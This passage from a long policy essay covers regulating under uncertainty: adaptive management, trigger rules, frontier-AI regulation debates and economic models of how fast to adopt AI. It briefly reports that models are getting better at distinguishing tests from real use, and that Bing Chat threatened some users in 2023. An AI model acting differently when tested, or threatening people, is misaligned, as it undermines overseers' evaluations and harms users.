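Walters set a demanding standard, and his findings apply more directly to learning by doing than to a plan like London's. Whenever managers cut a catch or change the flow from a dam as a test, somebody loses money. A plan like London's can adapt without any experiment, because the sea rises whatever the agency does.

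A programme for regulating duck hunting in the United States has done better. Since 1995 the US Fish and Wildlife Service has used surveys of mallards and their breeding ponds to help choose each year's hunting rules from a short list of packages, which range from liberal rules to a closed season. Conditions were unusually good for this approach because the surveys had been running since 1955 and managers set the rules every year, so they can reverse a mistake the next season.

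An indicator can also be misleading for years. Off Newfoundland in the 1980s, trawlers' catch rates stayed high while the number of cod fell, because the fleet kept finding the shoals that were left. Canada closed the fishery in 1992, after the stock had collapsed. Catch rates were cheap to collect, but they depended on how good the crews were at finding fish as well as on how many fish there were.

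### When nobody has to act

American courts have tested whether adaptive plans bind anyone. In 2007 a federal judge in California rejected a plan to protect the delta smelt, a small fish threatened by the pumps that send water to farms and cities. The plan set triggers for its indicators, but reaching one only required a group of experts to meet and make recommendations, which managers could refuse. The judge found that this left the fish's protection too uncertain to satisfy the Endangered Species Act.

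In 2011 a federal appeals court reviewed the government's decision to take the grizzly bears around Yellowstone off the list of threatened species. Whitebark pines, whose seeds the bears eat, were dying, and officials said they would monitor the effects and adapt. The court held that officials cannot answer scientific uncertainty just by invoking adaptive management.

Agencies have won such cases too. In 2010 another appeals court upheld a plan that let officials adjust wildlife protection around a Wyoming gas field as they learned more. That case concerned a law that mainly requires agencies to study and disclose environmental effects, while the Endangered Species Act requires them to protect species. The legal scholars Robert Fischman and J. B. Ruhl examined all published federal rulings on such plans up to the start of 2015 and found that courts objected most often to unclear objectives,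 missing thresholds for monitoring, and thresholds with no defined action attached.

By that standard, the Thames plan sets good thresholds but only weakly obliges anyone to act on them. The Environment Agency's *What needs to be done across the estuary* gives councils until 2030 to work with communities on plans for their riversides, and gives the owners of the defences until 2040 downstream and 2050 upstream to adapt or raise them. But organisations and landowners other than the agency maintain 88 per cent of the 3,000 or so walls and embankments. If an owner in London fails to maintain a defence, an act of 1879 lets the agency do the work and charge the owner. Outside the area that act covers, the agency has no express power to force owners to do maintenance. UK Climate Risk's *TE2100 Advisory Group* reports that the plan's advisory group wrote to the environment secretary to ask for a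 footing in planning law, long-term funding and a review of privately owned defences.

### When people renegotiate the trigger, or cannot rely on the rule

Even a legally binding trigger can fail if the people who wrote it can change it. In 1997 Congress adopted a formula that would automatically cut what Medicare paid doctors whenever spending grew faster than a target. It cut payments in 2002. From 2003 Congress postponed each new cut, which made the next one larger. By 2012 doctors faced a cut of about 27 per cent, which hardly any politician was willing to allow. Congress abolished the formula in 2015, after 17 postponements.

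Congress may have been right each time, since a cut of that size could have driven doctors out of the programme. The mistake was tying the trigger to an action too severe to carry out. People are more likely to carry out a small, early step, such as applying for permission to build, than a large one that falls on a well-organised group all at once. It also helps if whoever wants to change a trigger has to publish what they have learned since they set it. If the only new fact is that demand has reached 88 million litres, the authority has no reason to move the trigger to 92.

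People who have to invest, however, cannot rely on a rule that may change. The American tax credit for wind power expired several times because Congress had passed it for only a few years at a time. In 2000, 2002 and 2004, the years affected by these lapses, new capacity fell by roughly three quarters or more from the year before. Some of the fall occurred because developers had rushed to finish before the deadline, but manufacturers still had to plan factories around the cycle. Insurance Business' *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* advises brokers to check whether their clients' cover still assumes that the barrier will last until 2070.

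A government that cannot commit to keeping a rule can still reduce this uncertainty by committing to how it will change it. It could promise three years' notice, publish the formula that links an indicator to a limit, or exempt existing plants for a time. Each promise gives up some flexibility. Three years' notice adds three years to the lead time, so the trigger has to come earlier. A ten-year exemption for existing plants prevents the government from using the rule to stop any harm they do during that time.

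## Whether to regulate advanced AI before the evidence is in

Governments considering rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have less evidence than the water authority and less time to collect more. AI systems gain abilities quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Lawmakers who act too early may entrench useless or harmful rules, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, calls this the "evidence dilemma" and recommends no particular policy.

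The report covers evidence published before December 2025. By then AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. A minister who read the report in October 2026 was relying on evidence at least ten months old. If progress had continued at the same pace, agents could by then complete tasks about two and a half times as long.

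### Uncertainty, values and rivalry

The decision is difficult partly because it is uncertain what a model can do and how people will use it. Tests before release only partly reduce this uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they did about as well as the originals on standard tests. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use. Some of the evidence therefore comes only after people start using the model.

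Governments could get other information without waiting, because developers already have it. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems arose in training and how their models did in internal tests, but they keep much of this secret. Outsiders can rarely repeat the work, since training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Better evidence would not settle the conflicts between values. A freely available model can help speakers of a minority language that large companies neglect, and someone else can use the same model to make sexual images of a person without their consent.

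Rivalry is a separate problem. A company that delays a release to run more tests may lose customers to a less cautious one, and a government may fear that strict rules would only help its rivals abroad. More research on a model's risks does not remove either concern. Removing them takes rules that also bind competitors, or measures that do not slow anyone down.

### Relying on markets and existing law

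Some people would leave AI to markets and existing law. The libertarian writer Adam Thierer argues for "permissionless innovation", in which governments enforce existing law and help industry set voluntary standards. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, reject this position but think history offers it considerable support. They believe overregulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because cheap reactors would have replaced fuels that pollute the air. They also cite a 1992 American law on home taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete.

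The main weakness of this position is that existing law often works through lawsuits after the harm is done. Bengio and colleagues point out that harm from AI may be diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that legal liability for it is unclear. Lawsuits also deter too little when the damage exceeds what a company can pay. If a company worth $50 billion releases a model that causes $500 billion of damage, its victims can recover at most a tenth of their losses, so the fear of lawsuits gives the company a reason to guard against only a tenth of the damage. Lawmakers could require the company to buy insurance, but that would be a new regulation.

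Winter and Bullock add that supporters of this position tend to assume, without saying so, that AI's capabilities will remain fairly modest. If AI becomes as powerful as some of them hope, it will have major military uses, and nobody thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons. The comparison is a little unfair, since a general-purpose model has thousands of harmless uses. Still, it suggests that some future models will need rules, though not which models or when.

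### Demanding strong evidence first

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the most expensive AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and wrote that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". The investor Martin Casado argued that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. The same year Rishi Bommasani and 16 coauthors published an article calling for evidence-based AI policy, in which risks would have to meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopted "highly committal policy".

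The best argument for waiting for evidence is that a mistaken law can last for years. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so it is unlikely to correct an error quickly. Lawmakers who do not know how a harm would happen also cannot tell which safeguard would prevent it.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and they have no record of a kind of disaster that has never happened. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine flights before it broke apart during its tenth launch. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, because a shuttle with a 28 per cent chance of failure on each flight would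 still complete nine in a row about one time in twenty.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In food regulation, for example, banning an ingredient is substantive, while requiring nutrition labels is procedural. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence.

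"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 measures that would help governments gather evidence about AI risks, including registration of frontier models, risk assessments by outsiders, documented shutdown procedures and incident reports. By the paper's count, in February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of them and the United States one, a government institute for AI safety. The paper treats written records as the most important, because a court can later order a company to produce them. Lawyers therefore often advise companies not to write dangers down, and a legal duty to record them would remove that choice.

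Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tactics of tobacco companies. Such calls can be insincere, as the tobacco case shows, but the evidence against smoking was stronger. When a cancer doctor urged Congress in 1965 to wait for a thorough understanding, the Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking caused lung cancer. Nobody outside the AI companies has comparable evidence of catastrophic risk. Casper and colleagues also object that five of the 17 researchers had industry ties that the article did not disclose. Readers have good reason to know this, but the ties do not make the argument wrong.

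The two groups are closer than the dispute suggests, because the 17 researchers set their high standard only for highly committal policies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025) recommended more transparency, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents. Five of the 17 co-wrote it, and California passed a transparency law three months later. The groups still disagree about how to treat a danger that may leave no clear evidence until it has caused great harm.

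### Acting on precaution

Advocates of precaution want strict rules before anyone has proved the danger. They might ban some AI research, or require companies to show that a system is safe before developing it, much as drug regulators require proof before a medicine goes on sale. Their best argument is that the worst harms would be permanent, while a society that waits can usually still have the benefits later. Sachs's argument for making firms prove their products safe also applies, since AI companies know the most about their own models.

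Gardiner's version of the precautionary principle applies only where people care little about what they might gain by taking the risk. AI seems to fail this condition, because it might bring new medicines and higher incomes, which most people care about. Supporters of precaution can answer that regulation would delay those gains by only a few years. Whether that is true depends on how long the rules last and what other countries do.

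Winter and Bullock doubt that restrictions in democracies would reduce the risk of catastrophe, because authoritarian states would almost certainly continue the research. They add that powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so some catastrophic risks are reasons against restriction. With so little evidence, they fall back on the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run.

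That rule of thumb is weaker for AI than for most inventions, because it comes from technologies that could not have destroyed civilisation. The record could not include one that had, because the society that built it would not have survived to record it. The argument about foreign research is stronger, though it applies more to rules in one country than to rules shared by several.

Governments can take precautions without banning advanced AI. In 2025 several developers tested new models and could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons, so they released them with extra safeguards. A law could require the same response from every developer without restricting most uses.

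### Radical Optionality

Winter and Bullock, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, propose a fourth course. Governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and quickly build the ability to regulate well if it becomes necessary. They base the proposal on four assumptions:

1. Transformative AI, which would change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, may really arrive within ten years.
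2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how best to manage them.
3. A technology with such military importance will need some government oversight.
4. Governments need years to build the institutions for that oversight.

A preview version of the essay's website had a fifth assumption, that the benefits will probably outweigh the risks. Winter and Bullock dropped it from the final list, but the proposal still depends on something like it. Someone could accept the other four assumptions, which support building capacity, and still want strict limits today. The reason for putting off the limits is the belief that they would probably do more harm than good.

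The fourth assumption is about lead time. Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every six months. If a government needs three years to build an agency and one more to bring in a rule, it has to start by the time the ability is at 1/256 of the danger level, because four years contain eight doublings. If the agency already exists, the government can wait until the ability reaches a quarter of that level, when it will know far more about what it is regulating.

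The table lists the main measures and the drawbacks that Winter and Bullock concede.

| Measure | What a government would gain | Conceded drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential reports to an agency, and published safety plans | Knowledge of risks, and practice in handling secrets | Burdensome if badly designed |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Warnings that a company would rather suppress | Frivolous lawsuits, and the loss of some trade secrets |
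| Definitions that an agency can update | Rules that keep up with the technology | Less democratic control, and less certainty for small firms |
| Testing by governments and independent bodies | Its own evidence and trained staff | Public money |
| Security standards for model weights | Control over who has the model | Compliance costs for companies that want federal contracts |

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Winter and Bullock want the federal government to write detailed standards for protecting weights. The standards would be voluntary at first, and the government could later make them a condition of its grants and contracts.

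They argue that whistleblowers need protection because a company can endanger the public without breaking any law. California's 2025 law protects only those employees of frontier developers who work on catastrophic risks. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect anyone who tells the appropriate agency about a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, whether or not it is illegal.

California's SB 1047 shows why some people want legal definitions that an agency can update. The bill would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after it was vetoed, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model. The full cost was higher because that figure excludes earlier experiments, but a fixed threshold would still have become outdated quickly.

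Winter and Bullock also want governments to hire more experts than they need today, and perhaps to keep a reserve of private specialists for emergencies. They leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals because a government could use them against its opponents. They oppose preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws, until Congress has decided what should replace those laws.

### Whether the measures cost almost nothing

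Winter and Bullock claim that their measures would place "only negligible burdens" on AI companies. The claim is most convincing for reporting requirements. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required developers of the most advanced models to report their safety tests and security measures. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have sent one email every few months. None of the affected companies objected to the basic idea, though some asked for changes.

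A duty to report safety tests to the government adds little to a company's costs if the company already runs those tests. If the duty makes the company run new tests, compliance costs more but also does more for safety. The cheapest measures are therefore useful mainly for what the government learns from them, and making companies much more careful is likely to cost more.

Other measures are more burdensome. Winter and Bullock concede that outside audits are slightly more burdensome than reporting. Protecting weights from a foreign intelligence service would probably mean limiting what each employee can see, which slows research. A definition that officials can change at short notice also makes it harder for a small company to know whether the law will soon apply to it.

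Supporters of early regulation assume that AI will be very important, which also makes delay expensive. If transformative AI will be worth $10 trillion a year, a measure that delays it by one week costs about $190 billion, even if the paperwork costs little. The proposed measures may not cause such a delay, but their supporters have to check each one for it.

The same assumption leads Winter and Bullock to say that governments should spend almost unlimited money and effort on these measures. They argue that even a 5 per cent chance of some good effect would justify the cost. This may support a much larger budget, but it does not help an official choose between two measures, because nearly any measure would meet that standard. The choice matters because there are few qualified experts, and those who spend the year reading routine reports have no time to test models.

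### Whether deferral favours the builders

While governments prepare, companies keep building AI and gaining customers, money and political influence, and other businesses come to depend on their products. A restriction that would have been easy to impose at first becomes difficult, as Collingridge warned.

Winter and Bullock would probably answer that sweeping limits had no realistic chance of becoming law soon, so deferring them gives up little. They also think a well-informed government is less likely to overreact in a crisis, which gives companies a reason to support the plan. Several have supported parts of it, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which have called for more government testing. Their support may mean the measures are sensible, or that large companies can comply easily while smaller rivals would struggle to.

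The proposal would have governments regulate "when and if it becomes clear that regulation is needed", which is as vague as a promise to reconsider the dam if demand grows quickly. Winter and Bullock mention rules that take effect only when a stated condition is met, but they do not propose a condition.

Legislators could fill the gap by passing such a rule now. It could, for example, forbid releasing any model that gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon in independent tests, until its safeguards pass a second set of tests. The rule would cost companies little while no model met the condition, and companies would find it harder to argue for more time once a model met it.

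### Which choices can be undone

Deferral is safest when the choice made in the meantime is reversible. Governments and companies face decisions that differ greatly in this respect.

| Choice | How to undo it | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Require reports from developers | Repeal the duty | Little, unless secrets have leaked |
| Offer a model only through the developer's servers | Change or withdraw it | Harm already done |
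| Postpone a law | Bring it into force later | Harm during the delay |
| Override state laws without a federal replacement | Persuade Congress to pass another law | Years without rules |
| Publish a model's weights | Impossible once people have copies | Every copy |

### Publishing model weights

Anyone can download an open-weight model, adapt it and run it on their own computers. Researchers can study it closely, and hospitals can use it without sending patients' data to another company. But users can also remove its safeguards. Websites can take down their copies, which stops many casual users, but Bengio and colleagues note that determined people can still get the model elsewhere. The publisher also cannot repair a fault for all users at once, as a company that runs a model on its own servers can.

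In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the American president, recommended against restricting open-weight AI models at that time. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good. It advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew.

Open-weight models then improved quickly. DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, and in August OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since 2019. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. Meanwhile, the government lost part of its means of monitoring when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the Commerce Department's reporting rule in January 2025 and the department abandoned the rule. His AI Action Plan that July encouraged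 open-weight models. A federal testing centre continued to evaluate some models, including DeepSeek's, but the government had followed NTIA's advice to allow open-weight models more closely than its advice to monitor them for danger.

A developer can run a pilot by offering the model on its own servers before releasing the weights, rather than choosing between publishing them now and never. Suppose immediate release would bring a benefit of 4 during the trial period, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the model is dangerous enough to cause a loss of 200. If the trial would reveal the danger, waiting gives up the 4 but avoids an expected loss of 10, so it is the better choice. The trial has to include attempts to remove the safeguards, because ordinary customers' use will not show what a criminal could do with the weights.

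Developers often say that a rival will soon publish something similar. If so, the harm may happen anyway, but so will most of the benefit. If the chance of this is 50%, the expected loss that waiting avoids falls to 5 and the benefit it gives up falls to 2, so waiting is still better for the public. The rival's plans do change what the company itself stands to lose.

Officials could judge each release by its marginal risk, but Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases add up. If each new model raises the risk by 10 per cent compared with the models already available, ten releases multiply it by about 2.6. A regulator should therefore also limit the total risk.

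### Postponing and overriding laws

The European Union's AI Act sets strict duties for "high-risk" uses, such as helping to choose job applicants. Those duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. According to The National Law Review, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

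The delay had a better reason than a general wish for more research, because the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. Lawmakers can check whether those standards exist by the new dates. But the change came so late that careful companies had already paid to prepare, and they may be slower to prepare next time. Bringing a postponed duty into force later will also not undo the harm to someone who misses out on a job because a faulty system rejects them in 2027.

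In the United States, states have regulated before the federal government. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. WXXI News and Mondaq report that New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027 and requires developers to register from November 2026. Both laws are mostly what Casper and colleagues call process regulation.

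By early October 2026 Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI, and the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary. In 2025 members of Congress proposed to bar states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, later cut to five, without putting federal rules in their place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. That December the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them.

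Supporters of a federal override reasonably worry that 50 different sets of rules would be expensive to follow. Winter and Bullock answer that Congress can override particular state laws once they prove burdensome. They would prefer a single federal transparency law that replaces the state versions in the same bill, so that there is always a transparency law in force.

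## How long to delay more capable AI

A reporting law gives a government information about what AI developers are doing, but it doesn't settle how fast they should go. Since 2024, several economists and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have formally modeled that choice. Their conclusions range from adopting AI slowly to launching it at once despite a large risk of human extinction. Most of the disagreement comes from a few differing assumptions about what people learn and lose while they wait.

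### Learning by waiting and learning from use

In "Regulating Transformative Technologies" (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman imagine a society that chooses how quickly each sector of its economy adopts a new technology. The technology is more productive than the old one, but it may be disastrously misused. If that happens, some of the sectors that have adopted it cannot go back to the old technology. Nobody knows at the start whether the new technology is dangerous, but people learn by waiting, because each year without a disaster is some evidence that it is safe.

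Suppose people initially estimate a 20 per cent chance that a technology is dangerous, and that if it is, there is a 10 per cent chance each year of finding out. After ten years with no sign of danger, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 8 per cent. Adopting it may then be worthwhile in a sector where the risk was previously too high. Acemoglu and Lensman find that it is best to adopt the technology gradually, typically slowly at first and then faster. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. Without regulation, firms adopt too fast because they do not pay for all the damage.

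The economist Joshua Gans objected that the evidence may not arrive this way. In "How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption" (2025), regulators learn about harms from real use. If nobody uses the technology in the example, the chance that it is dangerous is still 20 per cent after ten years, and the delay has achieved nothing. Gans finds that learning from use generally favours faster adoption, because harms come to light sooner and regulators can respond. The case for faster adoption is stronger when people can withdraw the technology afterwards.

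Each assumption suits some risks better than others. A company may not learn how often a chatbot gives bad medical advice until many people have used it, but researchers can test an unreleased model to see whether it helps novices make a pathogen. Gans's argument is weakest for a harm that is both severe and permanent, because clear evidence of the risk might not appear until the harm has happened.

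### How much extinction risk growth is worth

In "The A.I. Dilemma: Growth versus Existential Risk" (2024), Charles Jones models people choosing how long to run an AI that makes the economy grow faster but carries the same chance of human extinction, which is irreversible, every year. They already know the risk, so the main trade-off doesn't include learning about it. How long they choose to run the AI depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

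Suppose the AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year. Suppose also that people can switch it off at any time and keep what they have gained, and that at today's income a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption.

If every doubling of consumption is worth the same, the value of being alive is 6 + ln(c), where c is consumption compared with today. Each year of AI adds 0.10 to this value but carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction. People should therefore stop using AI when the value reaches 10, because the expected loss from another year then equals the gain. This takes 40 years, by which time people are about 55 times richer but have run a total extinction risk of 33 per cent.

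If each doubling is worth only half as much as the one before, the value of being alive is 7 − 1/c. People should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have accepted a total risk of about 4 per cent. Even unlimited wealth would raise the value of life only from 6 to 7, so it would not justify an extinction risk above one in seven.

The two cases correspond to a relative risk aversion of 1 and 2. Gollier and colleagues found that estimates of this quantity vary enormously, so economists can't use them to settle which value is right. Jones also finds that people should tolerate far more risk if AI lowers death rates as well as raising incomes, because a second extra decade of life may be worth nearly as much as the first, while a second car is worth less than the first.

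### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Society learns by waiting in Acemoglu and Lensman's model and by doing in Gans's. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two. In its model, a company chooses the scale of a technology over time and can never reduce it. Scale can mean how far the company has developed the technology or how widely it has deployed it. The technology is either good or bad for society, and a larger scale increases the benefit or harm. People learn more about which it is as the scale grows and as time passes. Some evidence requires both, such as a side effect that appears only after many people have used a product for years.

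The company knows at least as much as the regulator. It gains and loses when society does, but it bears less of the harm or takes more of the gains, so it favors expansion more than society does. The regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or exactly how the company's interests differ from society's. The regulator can use taxes, subsidies, bans or any mix of these.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a regulator does best with a simple cap on how fast the company expands the technology. The regulator sets the cap at the pace it would choose if it ran the company itself with only its own information, and revises the cap as evidence arrives. The company may go slower without paying anything.

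For example, a company wants to run a new system in ten cities. The system has a 30 per cent chance of being harmful. Each year in each city is worth 1 to society if the system is safe and −2 if it is harmful. Running it in one city for a year reveals whether it is harmful, but the company cannot withdraw it from a city once it is there. The company bears only a tenth of any harm. The table shows the expected totals over two years if society and the company each make their own best choice in the second year.

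| Cities in the first year | Total for society | Total for the company |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 6.5 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 12.8 |

The company would start in all ten cities, but starting in one is best for society. The regulator should therefore limit the company to one city in the first year, then allow the other nine only if the evidence is good.

No rule can guarantee more than 6.5 because, for all the regulator knows, the company has no extra information. In that case, a rule can at best make the company do what the regulator would have done, which is worth 6.5.

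The cap always achieves at least that much on average. If the company expands as fast as the cap allows, expansion follows the regulator's own path. If it goes slower, it must have bad news or expect news worth waiting for. A company that bears little of the harm and still holds back has a reason that applies even more strongly to society. If the company already knew from private tests whether the system was safe, it would not deploy a harmful one, and society's average would rise to 7.7. A tax might also slow the company down, but a regulator that doesn't know the company's interests can't tell whether the tax is too low to stop a reckless company or so high that it stops a safe project.

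The second theorem explains why the regulator will want to keep the cap. A company can plan around the rule if it expects the regulator to give way, as Congress did over the Medicare cuts. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a rule time-consistent if, whatever has happened so far, no other rule for the remaining time would do at least as well for the regulator in every case and better in some.

Some other rules give the same guarantee as the cap. For example, the regulator could use the same cap but also reward the company for getting close to it. That reward might persuade a company with bad news to keep expanding, so the regulator would later want to cancel the reward. The regulator would never want to abandon the plain cap, because at every date the cap is the limit it would choose afresh on the evidence available. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if there are finitely many possible scales, no other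 rule has both the best guarantee and this consistency.

These results depend on several assumptions:

- The regulator can observe the scale and enforce the cap. A company that can train a model in secret, or move to a country without a cap, escapes it.
- There is only one company. With rivals, a company might hold back or rush for reasons that have nothing to do with safety.
- The company is at least as keen to expand as society. A company protecting an older product might hold back a useful technology, and the cap would not make it speed up.
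- The regulator has a probability that the technology is bad and a value for each outcome. The guarantee covers ignorance about the company, but not ignorance about the technology.
- The regulator has one unchanging aim. A real regulator may abandon a good cap after an election or under pressure from the industry.

The cap also has to apply to something inspectors can measure, such as the number of customers an AI system has or the computing power a developer uses to train it. But a developer that finds a more efficient training method can build a more dangerous model with the same computing power. The regulator would then have to lower the cap on computing power to keep the same limit on danger.

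In an extension, waiting also gives people time to make a bad technology safe, which is harder at large scale. The same kind of cap is still best, but the regulator has to include this benefit when calculating the path.

### Bostrom's estimate of the right delay

*Technology Speed Limits* does not estimate how many years a delay should last. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates this for superintelligence, which usually means AI far more capable than any human. He counts only the interests of people alive today. Because about 170,000 people die every day, he compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

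His first model compares launching now with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that if the launch succeeds, new medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. If the risk of failure is x, launching now gives an expected 1,400 × (1 − x) years and never launching gives 40. Launching is better if x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

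That threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33 per cent. The comparison also leaves out the option of launching later, just as the usual test of the reservoir leaves out delay.

Bostrom's next model includes that option. Safety research makes a launch less risky each year, but people keep dying in the meantime. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before a launch, 1/40 or 0.025, and m₁ the rate after a successful one, 1/1,400 or about 0.0007. The risk of failure starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r, so after t years it is p₀e^(−rt). The life expectancy of people alive today is highest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to:

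(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

If r is 20 per cent a year, this is 0.0243 ÷ 0.225, or about 11 per cent. From a starting risk of 50 per cent, the wait is ln(0.5 ÷ 0.108) ÷ 0.2, or about 7.7 years.

When the risk of failure is 11 per cent, the gain from waiting another year equals the loss. Safety research would lower the risk by about 2.2 percentage points over the year. But 2.5 per cent of people would die before the launch, and with an 89 per cent chance of success, waiting would also lose about 2.2 per cent of what everyone hopes to gain. Earlier, when the risk is higher, the same research lowers it by more, so waiting is worthwhile.

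In this example, about 17 per cent of the people alive today would die during the wait. Average life expectancy would still be about 1,040 years, compared with 700 for launching at once and about 860 for waiting 20 years.

Bostrom states safety progress slightly differently, as the share of the remaining risk that research removes each year. If the starting risk is 50 per cent and research removes 20 per cent of it a year, his formula gives a launch after 7.3 years, when the risk has fallen to 9.8 per cent. The table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* omits the 5 and 20 per cent rates, but the formula reproduces its figures for the same starting risk at the other rates shown here.

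| Share of the risk removed each year | Risk at which to launch | Wait from a risk of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 20% | 9.8% | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 1.0 year |

(One published figure appears to be wrong. For a starting risk of 95 per cent and progress of 1 per cent a year, the table gives a wait of 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4.)

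The wait is short when safety research progresses either very fast or very slowly. If research removes 90 per cent of the risk each year, a launch is fairly safe within two years and waiting longer gains little. If it removes only 1 per cent a year, waiting a year lowers a 50 per cent risk by half a percentage point, while 2.5 per cent of people die. The wait is longest, at about 9.6 years, when research removes 7 or 8 per cent of the risk a year. A short wait can therefore mean that a launch will soon be safe, with a 1 per cent risk, or that nobody knows how to make it safe and the risk at launch is 50 per cent.

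Bostrom then adds new assumptions about what people value, one at a time. The next table shows the wait after each addition when the starting risk is 50 per cent.

| Assumptions | Research removes 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| People discount future years at 3% a year | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life after success is also twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
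| Extra years of life also lose value | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

People with quite different values can agree to wait three to four years if safety research is quick, but if it is slow, changing only the discount rate turns an immediate launch into a 29-year delay.

### Pausing late and testing

Bostrom expects safety progress to be fastest just after developers have built a system that is ready to launch, because researchers can then study the system and use it in their work. The gains shrink after a year or so because the easiest improvements come first. Under these assumptions, the best plan is often to pause for a few months or years once the system is ready, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some of his scenarios, it is also worth speeding up development before that point to reach the pause sooner.

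This advice depends on people pausing when the system is ready. A company that speeds up early and then finds a rival close behind may feel unable to pause, and it will have given up years of slower development without getting the pause in return. The assumption that research goes fastest on the finished system is plausible, but Bostrom chose the rates himself rather than estimating them from data.

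In another version, nobody knows the starting risk, which could be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent. Researchers test the system each time they have removed another 20 per cent of the risk, and it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Such tests reveal a very high risk fairly quickly, but they barely distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one, because systems with those risks pass nine and eight times in ten respectively. The best plan is now a rule to launch after enough good results and keep working after bad ones, rather than a fixed date, much like an adaptive plan or a revisable cap.

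### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that Bostrom counts only people alive today, so his model gives no weight to all the future generations that extinction would prevent. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality.

Changing a single input shows how much this matters. Suppose the aim is for humanity to survive, and the yearly chance of extinction from causes other than AI is 0.1 per cent. That figure replaces the 2.5 per cent death rate as the danger of waiting. If the risk of a launch still falls by 20 per cent a year, the launch should happen when that risk reaches about 0.5 per cent instead of 11 per cent, and the wait from a 50 per cent risk grows from under 8 years to 23. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder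 that weighs these two dangers, and Bostrom himself argued in a 2003 paper that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

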